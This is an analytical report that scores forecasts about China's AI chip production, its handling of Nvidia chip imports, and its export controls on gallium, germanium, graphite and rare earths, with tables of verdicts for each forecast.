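|---|---|---|
| Huawei, September 2025 | About 600,000 910Cs | Unresolved, probably too high |
| McGuire's median case, December 2025 | One million Huawei AI chips | Unresolved, probably too low |
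| McGuire, December 2025 | China's shortage of AI chips gets worse | Right |
| TrendForce, December 2025 | Chinese suppliers have about half of China's high-end AI chip market | Unresolved, on course at mid-year |
| Huawei, 2026 | $12 billion in revenue from AI chips | Unresolved |
| Huawei, 2026 | About 750,000 950PRs | Unresolved |
| Cambricon | 500,000 AI chips | Unresolved, probably far too high |
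| Nvidia, 2025 | SMIC will have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026 | Uncheckable |

ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across its whole Ascend range. Huawei may make fewer 910Cs than planned but far more dies. Epoch AI's estimate implies 430,000 910Cs and about 3 million dies, because Huawei switched much of its production to the 950, which has smaller dies.

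Huawei's revenue forecast looks achievable. Tom's Hardware reports that it is based on orders already received and would be at least 60% more than the $7.5 billion of 2025. Dividing the 2025 revenue by IDC's count gives about $9,200 per processor. At that price, the 572,000 processors of the first half would have brought in about $5.3 billion, or 44% of the forecast. Huawei expected to ship most of its 950PRs in the second half, and their price has reportedly risen by about 20%. But the 950PR may sell for less than the 910C, and the revenue may include more than processors.

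Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, had 5% of a market of about 2 million chips in the first half of the year, or roughly 100,000. To reach 500,000 for the year, it would need about 400,000 in the second half, four times as many. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) predicted that the two companies would dominate the market for AI servers. In IDC's figures, Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, was ahead of Cambricon with 7%.

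### Half of a market that is short of chips

TrendForce's forecast of a domestic share of about half is close to what IDC found for the first half of 2026. Nvidia had 34% of shipments, Huawei had 28%, and four other Chinese suppliers had 19% between them, so the named Chinese companies had 47% in total. The remaining 19% includes smaller Chinese suppliers, so the full domestic share is between 47% and 66%. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put it above half.

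Other sources give very different figures for Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, while IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months. IDC did not say which products these were or whether they included the most advanced ones, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If Huang were right, the five named Chinese companies alone would have about 71% of the market. Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but Huawei also admitted that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

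Bernstein said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% "in the coming years". It has been right about the direction so far, since the share fell to 55% in 2025 and IDC later put it at 34%. The 8% forecast can't be checked, because Bernstein set no date and said only that the share "could" fall that far.

Chinese suppliers' share rose partly because Nvidia shipped fewer chips. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, a drop of more than 500,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by at most about 270,000. Suppose Chinese suppliers had exactly half of the 2 million chips. If Nvidia had shipped as many as the year before and everyone else's sales had stayed the same, the Chinese share would have been about 40%.

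A large domestic share is therefore compatible with the shortage that Kok and colleagues described in November 2026. McGuire correctly forecast the shortage because he expected demand to outgrow Chinese production. The American rule of 16 November worsened an existing shortage, since Chinese companies were already scrambling for capacity abroad.

The shortage contradicts Nvidia's warning that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", since Huawei could not satisfy demand in China. Nvidia forecast the number of chips much more accurately than the US government did, but drew a worse conclusion from its forecast. Nvidia also predicted that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed shut out. Huawei's shipments did nearly double in a year, but a company that can't fill its orders does not make more chips because a competitor leaves. Nvidia's absence may instead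 have raised Huawei's prices, giving it more money to expand later.

Forecasts of Chinese production also leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would have access to the equivalent of about one million H100s overseas by the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The projected increase of 1.8 million is about twice the computing power of all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

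## Whether China would keep buying American AI chips

China was short of AI chips, and Nvidia's were better than anything Chinese companies could make. So Americans who argued about selling chips to China mostly assumed that it would buy whatever the United States allowed. Chinese companies tried to buy them, but their government stopped most of the purchases.

### An assumption both sides shared

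On 15 July 2025, just after the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on television. According to Quartz, he said China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, and the United States should therefore stay one step ahead "so they keep buying our chips". He wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software written for them. The same day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 "deprecated" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei, as Lowe reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025).

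Opponents also took Chinese demand for granted. Senator Slotkin's office (2025) wrote to Lutnick two weeks later that every chip sent to China narrowed the gap between the two countries' armed forces. In August the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed selling China chips only slightly better than its own and capping its total computing power at 10% of America's. The committee thought this would "extend Chinese dependence" on American hardware while holding back Chinese AI.

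These statements get no verdict, because none of them forecast how many chips China would buy.

In March 2026, after the government had also cleared the stronger H200, the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rules allowed exports of up to one million chips. If China bought them all, it would gain about four times the computing power that its own factories could produce that year. The institute added that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s for American customers.

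IFP's fourfold figure was probably too high. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so if a million H200s were four times China's 2026 production, China would make the equivalent of only 250,000 H100s that year. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei alone is 880,000, although that includes processors with foreign memory. By that estimate, a million H200s would still have roughly doubled Huawei's supply.

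### The H20 in 2025

Beijing had begun steering companies away from Nvidia before Lutnick spoke. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were discouraging purchases of the H20 through guidance rather than a formal ban. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that could let outsiders track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

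Officials then told large technology companies to halt their H20 orders. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting and that it had intensified the campaign against foreign chips.

In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased. Nvidia sold about $50 million of them that quarter.

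### The H200 in 2026

The H200, which President Trump cleared for sale to China in December 2025, was a much better chip than the H20. The US government would take 25% of each sale. A January 2026 BIS rule limited Nvidia to sending China at most half as many chips as it had shipped to American customers, and required it to certify that the exports would not delay American orders.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. According to IFP, Nvidia made about 250,000 more, then stopped production in early March because Beijing had not approved the imports. It moved the factory capacity to its next generation of chips. In mid-March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had obtained Chinese approvals and would restart production.

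Few chips arrived for months after that. The United States had licensed about ten Chinese buyers by May, but China's main planning agency also had to approve each purchase. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the American licences allowed each company up to 100,000. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of the chips in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by early November about 600,000 H200s had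 accumulated in Hong Kong and several internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 H200s, or roughly 4% of what Chinese companies had ordered by January.

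The halt was Nvidia's decision, so it is weaker evidence about China than the months before it. It came a day after BIS restricted remote access to AI chips, and Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls the same day. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) described the halt as a threat to the licensing deal between the two governments. But Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries. Huang, who had resigned earlier that month, returned as chief executive on 23 November, but Kok and colleagues expected this to help Chinese buyers very little.

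### How close to zero Nvidia fell

Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, while IDC's figure was 34%. The two are easier to reconcile if Huang meant only the advanced data centre chips that Nvidia sold under licence. Hardly any licensed H200s had reached China by mid-2026, so most of the Nvidia chips IDC counted must have been weaker products or have entered by other routes.

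Even the later sales were small for Nvidia. It reported earning $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended in October, so the $2.4 billion from China was about 2% of that.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

China's government has said little about its reasons for restricting the H200, so outsiders have to infer them from what officials did. The industry ministry and the planning agency did not answer Reuters' questions about the chips in Hong Kong.

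One possible motive is security. China's internet regulator raised security concerns publicly in 2025, when American lawmakers were proposing to require location tracking in exported AI chips. But officials probably weren't convinced that Nvidia's chips were unsafe, because a year later they let the country's leading AI developers train models on them. They may have worried more about supply. The United States had cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025, and a company that builds its services on American chips could lose its supply the same way.

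Beijing may also want to protect Chinese chipmakers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks it would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware. The conditions officials set in 2026 support his view. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that companies could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, but that Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference, the running of finished models. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so this rule let in foreign chips mainly where domestic ones could not do the job.

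The problem with this explanation is that Chinese chipmakers could not fill their existing orders in 2026, so imports would have taken few sales from them that year. Protection still makes sense if Beijing was thinking about software, because developers who write programs for Huawei's chips are likely to buy more of them later. Lutnick used the same reasoning to argue for selling American chips to China, so that Chinese developers would become addicted to American technology.

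China may also have been bargaining. It turned down the H20 in the summer of 2025, and in December the United States offered the far stronger H200. Some Chinese companies had shown little interest in the RTX 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for China, apparently because they hoped Washington would allow better ones, according to people close to the companies cited in Stan (2026), *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. But the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told companies to stop buying the chip, so the decision may not have been theirs.

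If Beijing was holding out for a better chip, however, it should have accepted the H200 when it came. It may have wanted something more valuable, such as the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese negotiators asked for in 2025, but there is no direct evidence that it offered to trade one for the other. Anger at Lutnick explains even less, because the guidance against the H20 was almost a year old when he spoke.

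A mix of protectionism and fear of another cutoff best fits the sequence of events. Beijing discouraged purchases of both weak and strong chips, before and after the insult. It made exceptions mainly where Chinese companies had no good substitute.

### What Chinese companies wanted

The companies behaved much as Lutnick expected. Apart from the two million H200s, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, worth over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card, made for workstations, is much weaker than Nvidia's best data centre chips, but Nvidia is allowed to sell it to China. Chinese customers ordered more than six million of the cards in total, while Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027.

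These numbers probably exaggerate what the companies needed. Nvidia had told its partners that they might receive only 5–10% of what they asked for, which gave buyers a reason to order extra. Commercial deliveries don't start until 2027, so nobody knows yet whether Beijing will hold back these chips too.

Prices are better evidence because buyers have to pay them. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $920,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Eight H200s alone cost $216,000 at the reported licensed price. The rest of the server accounts for some of the difference, but a large premium remains. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan.

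Blackwell servers are sold in China, so some people must be smuggling them. The size of this market is unknown. Reuters' sources said small quantities of H200s had also come in through intermediaries and indirect routes, but gave no number.

Renting chips abroad was a larger and mostly legal way around both governments' restrictions. A company that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia needed no import approval from Beijing, and American rules generally allowed such rentals before November 2026. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, says the training may have happened in data centres outside China, so the models are not proof of smuggling.

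Nvidia may therefore have earned much more from Chinese demand than from its sales to China. Critics of the company attribute as much as 20% of its revenue to customers linked to China. That would have been about $23 billion in the quarter that ended in October, nearly ten times its licensed sales to China. The critics have a reason to choose a high figure, but the investment bank Jefferies also forecasts that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year.

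Whether China kept buying American chips depends on whether "China" means the government or Chinese companies. The government resisted imports to the mainland, while companies kept looking for American computing power and found much of it in other countries. Beijing seems to have tolerated this, since its officials directed H200 buyers to Hong Kong.

### A coin toss on Metaculus

In January 2024 Metaculus opened *Will a Chinese firm make a large order* (2024), a question on whether a Chinese company would place a large order for AI chips from the United States or its allies before 2027. The final median forecast among 29 forecasters was 50%. Metaculus had resolved the question as "yes" by November 2025, before the United States cleared the H200 for export to China.

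Averaged over time, the crowd did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 22% to 75%.

The question was about an order, not whether Beijing would let the chips in, and Chinese companies ordered millions of chips that they never received. Someone who foresaw in 2024 that Beijing would block most deliveries should still have expected a "yes". Metaculus would have needed a second question, about the number of chips delivered to mainland China, to capture what happened later.

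### Who expected a refusal

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Metaculus crowd | 50% chance of a large Chinese order before 2027 | Happened; Brier score 0.50 |
| 2025 | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Beijing would "pocket" any relaxation of controls and go on replacing foreign technology | Partly right |
| August 2025 | Nvidia | $2–5 billion of H20 sales in a quarter, if geopolitical problems eased | Uncheckable |
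| Summer 2025 | TechRadar | China could leave Nvidia sooner than expected | Uncheckable |
| March 2026 | IFP | The rules could permit up to one million exports | Uncheckable |
| August 2026 | Nvidia | No data centre revenue from China | Wrong: $2.4 billion |
| November 2026 | Nvidia | No revenue from data centre chips in China next quarter | Unresolved |
| November 2026 | Jefferies | The remote access rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion | Uncheckable |

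Nvidia's August 2026 forecast comes from Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026), and its November forecast comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The August forecast was wrong, but it does not show that Nvidia's managers expected to sell nothing, because guidance to investors is often cautious.

Nobody in the sample clearly predicted China's refusal to buy American AI chips before it began. TechRadar suggested in the summer of 2025 that China might move away from Nvidia faster than expected, but officials were already discouraging purchases by then. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies came closer by correctly expecting that China would keep trying to replace American chips even if it had access to them. But it also expected Beijing to "pocket" the concession, which implies taking the chips,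 and Beijing left most of the H200s in Hong Kong.

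## Whether China would restrict mineral exports

China could also retaliate by refusing to sell minerals. It refines about 95% of the world's gallium, 92% of its germanium and 91% of its rare earths, according to *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. But most forecasters who discussed such a move between 2019 and early 2023 expected China to hold back. It did until 2023, when it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium.

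There was some reason to doubt that China would restrict mineral exports, because it had usually punished other countries by refusing to buy from them. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) lists undeclared bans on Norwegian salmon, Philippine bananas and Australian wine. Refusing American chips would have hurt China, which needed them. RAND's *Time for Resilient Critical Material Supply Chain Policies* names rare earths as the one case in which China had threatened to withhold its own goods. That case, a dispute with Japan in 2010, shaped many later forecasts.

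### The 2010 dispute with Japan

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler rammed Japanese coast guard ships near disputed islands, and Japan arrested the captain. *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012), published by the French research institute Ifri, reports that rare earth shipments from China to Japan then stopped for nearly two months. China denied imposing a ban.

China probably stopped rare earth exports to Japan deliberately. ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* cites a Japanese government survey in which all 31 firms that traded in rare earths reported obstacles. It also quotes a manager in China whom customs officials had told to "stop exports until the 29th". Some researchers doubt that China singled out Japan. Ifri pointed out that China had cut its export quota for the whole world by 40% that year, and that exporters had almost used it up. But an exhausted quota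 would not explain why the customs order had an end date.

Rare earth prices rose steeply. Cerium, one of the cheaper ones, cost $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 and later reached $150.55, according to HumanProgress. Dysprosium oxide, an ingredient of strong magnets, passed $1,400 a kilogram in 2011 but averaged $390 in 2022.

Because prices were high, mines opened or expanded in Australia and elsewhere, and manufacturers learned to use less. China's share of world production fell from 97% in 2010 to 71% in 2018. In 2014 China also lost a World Trade Organization case over its quotas. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018) concludes that the stoppage demonstrated China's leverage but undermined its goals, because Japan found other suppliers and moved closer to China's neighbours. China kept up its shipments when the island dispute flared up again in 2012.

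Most commentators concluded that the stoppage had backfired. But China's share had fallen in mining, and it still did at least 85% of the world's rare earth processing in 2019. A country that mines its own ore still depends on China if it has nowhere else to refine it. Japan had also released the captain, so Chinese officials may have thought the stoppage worked.

### The hints of May 2019

On 20 May 2019, days after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, Xi Jinping toured a rare earth magnet factory with his chief trade negotiator. On 29 May the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that it was "no mystery" whether rare earths would become a weapon against the United States.

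Two days later Scott Kennedy, a China specialist, predicted that Beijing was "unlikely to follow through". In ChinaFile's *What Exactly Is the Story with China’s Rare Earths?*, he called a cutoff only modestly more likely than China selling its $1.2 trillion of US government bonds. He argued that China had less leverage than in 2010, that the US military could probably get what it needed elsewhere, and that other governments would condemn China, which had already lost a case on the same issue. Barrett (2019), in *China’s Rare Earth Metals Aren’t the Trade War Weapon*, also considered the threat weaker than it looked.

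A few analysts took the hints more seriously. Stratfor (2019), a private intelligence company, saw signs that China might be preparing to act. A month later, three Chinese ministries surveyed the country's rare earth production. *This Is How to Solve America's Rare-Earths Dilemma* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considered the survey likely preparation for export controls.

China restricted no minerals that year, so Kennedy was right about the threat he was discussing. But the government was building the legal means to carry out such threats. The commerce ministry had been drafting an export control law since 2017, and the legislature adopted it in October 2020. One article of the law allows China to take countermeasures against any country that abuses its own export controls to harm China. The law was a better sign of later restrictions than the newspaper's threats, though it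 did not show when China would use it or on what.

### The quiet after October 2022

The American export controls of October 2022 did far more damage to China's chip industry than the Huawei listing, but China's first reaction was milder. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* called it "surprisingly muted" and attributed this partly to the Communist Party's congress, which had just begun.

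In December, Kennedy, by then at CSIS, called China's silence "a puzzle" in the South China Morning Post's *Normally bellicose China’s meek response to US chip restrictions raises eyebrows*. Jeffrey Moon, a former US trade official, thought China was too weak to respond because it could not do comparable harm and the Biden administration would answer any attempt with more sanctions. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, thought the Chinese government did not want to do more damage to an economy already suffering from Covid lockdowns.

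Yu Miaojie, an adviser to China's commerce ministry, had said in October that China could restrict rare earth exports. Moors and DiMolfetta (2022), writing for the financial data company S&P Global, found that American analysts dismissed the idea. Jeff McElroy, an analyst at S&P Global, called it "extremely unlikely" that China would use rare earths against the United States. Ross Embleton of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie stressed that China would lose sales. Chris Miller of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China wanted to keep the foreign investment it still had and that a cutoff would frighten other trading partners too.

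Miller's argument was the strongest of these. Lost sales were a weak reason for restraint, because American imports of rare earth metals and compounds from all countries were worth only $160 million in 2021. Almost any retaliation could scare off investors, and China was already struggling to attract them. But Miller assumed that China would have to retaliate drastically, and a licensing rule for two obscure metals would alarm far fewer investors than a rare earth embargo.

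The expectation that China would show restraint lasted into 2023. In February, Craig Allen, president of the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies in China, said China had no reason to retaliate because retaliation would only bring more restrictions (Broadband Breakfast, *China Not Retaliating on U.S. Export Policy*, 2023).

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group interpreted China's silence differently, telling the South China Morning Post in December that China was "taking a quiet approach". She said it was a "very likely scenario" that Chinese regulators would delay Intel's purchase of Tower Semiconductor until the deal expired, which happened in August 2023. Lu had looked for retaliation that China could deny, and her forecast was the most precise correct one in this part of the sample.

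### Gregory Allen's argument that the response began in 2018

In May 2023 Gregory Allen of CSIS argued that the decisive moment for China's leaders was the ZTE ban of April 2018, and that observers were looking for China's response in the wrong place and at the wrong time. In his view, the ban convinced the leaders that harsher American measures were inevitable, and they started preparing for them. China seemed to do little after October 2022 partly because it was already doing most of what it could.

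Allen also thought that commentators mistook retaliation for an end in itself. In Allen's view, China wanted to obtain advanced chips and AI, and would retaliate only to deter further controls. If so, forecasters should expect retaliation when China thinks it could still influence a country's decision. South Korea and Germany, for example, had not yet joined the controls. Excluding Micron from China could reward South Korea for staying out, since Samsung and SK Hynix would gain Micron's customers.

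Allen expected China to retaliate further. It was already delaying or blocking essentially all mergers that involved American chip companies, and it had opened a security review of Micron. Both steps went further than its retaliation in the ZTE dispute. He thought China might restrict rare earths, but judged that it had so far expected such a step to do "more harm than good".

The first part of his argument is hard to test, because if subsidies that began years before the October 2022 rules count as a response to them, so does almost any Chinese industrial policy. The second part was a good prediction, since China escalated twice within two months.

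### What China restricted, and what happened to exports

Gregory Allen thought Micron would probably fail its review and might lose the whole Chinese market, worth $3.3 billion a year to the company. The ban that followed in late May 2023 covered only operators of key infrastructure. Chinese officials cited security, but Allen wrote in *Time* that July that Chinese diplomats privately admitted the ban was retaliation.

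On 3 July 2023, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium. It announced the same requirement for graphite on 20 October 2023 and for antimony, which is used in ammunition as well as chips, on 15 August 2024. On 3 December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite. The commerce ministry justified the licence requirements on national security grounds, as the United States had done with its chip controls.

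Wachtmeister compared average monthly exports to all countries before and after each licence requirement, leaving out the first few months after it began, when exporters were still waiting for licences. The later period runs to October 2025, so it includes the effects of the ban. The last column gives the highest price after the controls compared with the price before them.

| Mineral | Licences required from | Change in exports | Peak price rise in Europe |
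|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, raw metal | August 2023 | −66% | 365% |
| Germanium, processed metal | August 2023 | −60% | 400% |
| Graphite, natural flakes | December 2023 | +2% | 15% |
| Graphite, spherical, for batteries | December 2023 | −19% | Not given |
| Antimony, raw metal | September 2024 | −94% | 437% |

Similar licensing rules had very different effects. Graphite exports soon recovered, partly because demand from electric car makers was weaker than expected and other countries also produce graphite. Exports of raw gallium and antimony almost stopped in 2025. Gallium prices rose much less inside China than in Europe, which gave Chinese manufacturers an advantage. Antimony prices were already rising before China announced the controls, so the controls don't account for the whole increase.

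### Whether, when and how severely

Many of these forecasts combined the questions of whether, how soon and how severely China would restrict mineral exports. For example, an analyst might see an 80% chance that China will retaliate by restricting mineral exports at some point, a 50% chance that it will do so within a year if it does, and a 30% chance that such a move would be severe. The chance of a severe cutoff within a year is then 12% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3). The analyst can truthfully call such a cutoff "unlikely", but readers may conclude that China will do nothing.

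The table shows which question each forecast mainly answered.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Kennedy | Beijing is unlikely to carry out its rare earth threat | Whether | Right |
| May 2019 | Stratfor | China may be preparing to restrict rare earths | Whether | Uncheckable |
| December 2022 | McElroy | China is extremely unlikely to use rare earths against the US | Whether | Wrong: it did in April 2025 |
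| December 2022 | Lu | China will probably delay the Intel–Tower deal until it expires | Whether | Right |
| February 2023 | Craig Allen | China has no reason to retaliate | Whether | Wrong |
| May 2023 | Gregory Allen | China will keep retaliating | Whether | Right |
| May 2023 | Gregory Allen | Micron will probably fail its review and could lose the whole Chinese market | How severely | Partly right |
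| July 2023 | Gregory Allen | The world can easily replace Chinese gallium and germanium | How severely | Wrong so far |
| 2023–2024 | RAND's crowd | 1% chance that dysprosium oxide reaches $1,000 a kilogram before July 2024 | How severely | Did not happen; Brier score 0.0002 |
| Early 2024 | Trivium China | More mineral controls in the year ahead | Whether and when | Right |

Analysts who expected China not to restrict mineral exports were mostly thinking of rare earths. McElroy's forecast held for more than two years, but it was of little use to companies that bought gallium. Kennedy's forecast earns a better rating because he was judging one particular threat, while McElroy set no time limit.

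Timing was the most neglected question, and no one in the sample predicted even the quarter of the first mineral controls. China announced them almost nine months after the American rules. But *Gaming out China's next export controls on critical minerals*, by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, points out that the gallium announcement came three days after the Netherlands issued its restrictions on chipmaking equipment. China may have been waiting to see whether American allies would join in. It responded quickly to later American rules, announcing graphite licence requirements three days after one and the December 2024 ban one day after another.

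Even that pattern has exceptions. Graphite is a battery material, and the European Union had opened an investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars five weeks before the graphite announcement, so China may have been warning Europe as well. Wachtmeister's timeline shows no new American chip control shortly before the antimony licences. New regulations under the export control law took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before China issued its ban, which helps explain how it could act so quickly.

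Trivium also predicted which minerals China would restrict. It scored 73 minerals, adding points for their importance to foreign industries and for China's share of production, and subtracting points if China imported the ore or relied on export sales. Its top eight were tungsten, rare earths, vanadium, magnesium, copper, indium, titanium and antimony. By April 2025 China had put controls on seven more metals or groups of metals, four of which were on that list. A random list of eight would have included about one. The order of the list was less useful. China restricted antimony first, but Trivium had ranked it eighth, partly because China imports much of its antimony.

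### A ban before the ban

Forecasters were worst at predicting how severe China's mineral export restrictions would be, and some misjudged their severity while they were in effect. Trivium wrote in early 2024 that it had found no evidence of China blocking mineral exports to its rivals, and thought foreign buyers had changed suppliers out of caution. Carnegie wrote in February 2025 that the licensing rules "did not stop the flow of exports".

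Exports continued to some countries, but Wachtmeister found in Chinese customs data that direct shipments of gallium and germanium to the United States and the Netherlands stopped when the licence requirement took effect in August 2023 and did not resume during the period studied. The data can't show whether officials refused licences or companies stopped applying. But American companies had been among the main buyers of Chinese germanium, and caution alone is unlikely to have stopped all their direct purchases while Japanese and German companies kept buying.

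The December 2024 ban therefore ended no direct trade in these two metals, because none was left. Its main new effect was to forbid companies in other countries from passing Chinese metal on to American customers. Carnegie thought buyers had probably been using such companies to get around the earlier controls. Gallium prices in Europe jumped again after the ban.

Gregory Allen expected Chinese supply to be easy to replace because gallium and germanium are by-products of processing aluminium and zinc ores, which many countries do. But a refinery needs extra equipment to recover them, and few companies outside China had invested in it. More than two years later, high prices suggested that new supply had not filled the gap. Allen was right, however, to call the licences a "warning shot", and he may have been right that most chip companies would suffer little, since several had said they expected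 no material effect.

RAND's crowd forecast the dysprosium price well, but its question would have been a poor indicator of a supply crisis. The question used the price at Chinese ports, which can stay low while export controls raise prices abroad, as happened with gallium.

China's current pause in its ban on mineral exports to the United States covers only one clause of the 2024 announcement, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*. Exporters presumably still need the licences that China introduced in 2023 and 2024. Direct sales to the United States had stopped under the licensing system alone, so suspending the ban does not guarantee that American buyers will get any metal.

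## How much force rare earth controls would have

By 2025 China had already restricted some mineral exports, and forecasters were arguing about how much harm such restrictions could do and whether they would make the United States back down. On 4 February, the day the United States imposed a new 10% tariff on Chinese goods, China announced that it would require licences to export tungsten, indium, bismuth, tellurium and molybdenum. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it did the same for seven rare earths.

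### The April 2025 licences

The 17 rare earths occur together in ore, and separating them takes a long chemical process. The April rule covers samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Most of these are heavy rare earths, which are the hardest to get outside China. Dysprosium and terbium matter most for industry. Neodymium magnets weaken when hot, so manufacturers add a little of either metal to the magnets in car motors and weapons.

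A Chinese exporter needs a licence whatever country the customer is in, and the commerce ministry decides case by case. The rule also covers magnets that contain the metals. It exempts electronic products made from such magnets, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so a foreign company that can't get a magnet may still be able to import a component that contains one.

Licensing also lets officials tighten supply without announcing anything. China had required licences for graphite exports since December 2023, but the United States had kept buying the spherical graphite used in batteries. Those shipments stopped completely in May 2025, during the tariff war, although Wachtmeister's timeline shows no new graphite rule that spring.

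### Reasons to expect weak controls or strong ones

Sceptics mostly reasoned from what followed China's 2010 dispute with Japan. An article on HumanProgress, first published in the Wall Street Journal in May 2025, said that smugglers had taken an estimated 15–30% of Chinese production abroad and that exporters had dodged export quotas by shipping lightly processed alloys. It also said that the American defence industry keeps stocks of rare earths and needs less than 0.1% of what the world consumes.

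Mining Journal, a trade magazine, called a complete ban "a bazooka that can only be fired once". High prices would pay for recycling, for reprocessing mining waste and for expanding the existing mines in California and Australia. A ban would also hurt Chinese producers, because unsold metal would push down prices at home. The technology magazine WIRED considered the April controls less devastating than Beijing wanted, according to the Payne Institute's *Bad News for China* (2025).

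Those who took the controls more seriously looked at processing. A CSIS report of 14 April, quoted by RFE/RL (2025), said no company in the United States was separating heavy rare earths. It predicted that exports would pause while Beijing set up its licensing system and that some American firms, especially in defence, would run short. *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's military primacy* (Matthews, 2025) said the controls could have a stronger effect than China's tariffs. EconoFact's *Can the U.S. Reduce Its Reliance on Imported Rare Earth Elements?* cites an estimate that building American refining and processing would take another 10 to 15 years.

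Much of this disagreement is about timescale. Mining Journal accepted that a shortage could do real damage but expected it to pass. A five-year shortage would still give China enough time to win a trade dispute.

The two sides also meant different things by a small dependence. Mining Journal pointed out that the rare earths in an electric car's motor magnet cost only a few dollars, so a tenfold price rise would hardly affect the price of the car. If they cost $5 and the car sells for $40,000, a tenfold rise adds $45, or about 0.1%. But if the carmaker can't get the magnet at any price, it can't finish the car, and a lack of $5 worth of rare earths holds up a $40,000 sale.

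### What happened to supplies and prices

China's magnet exports fell by 73% in May 2025. S&P Global reported that the shortage slowed car production, and *Beyond Beijing* (Kokina, 2025) describes wider supply problems in American industry. Neither source gives a figure for lost output, so the damage to factories is much less certain than the fall in trade.

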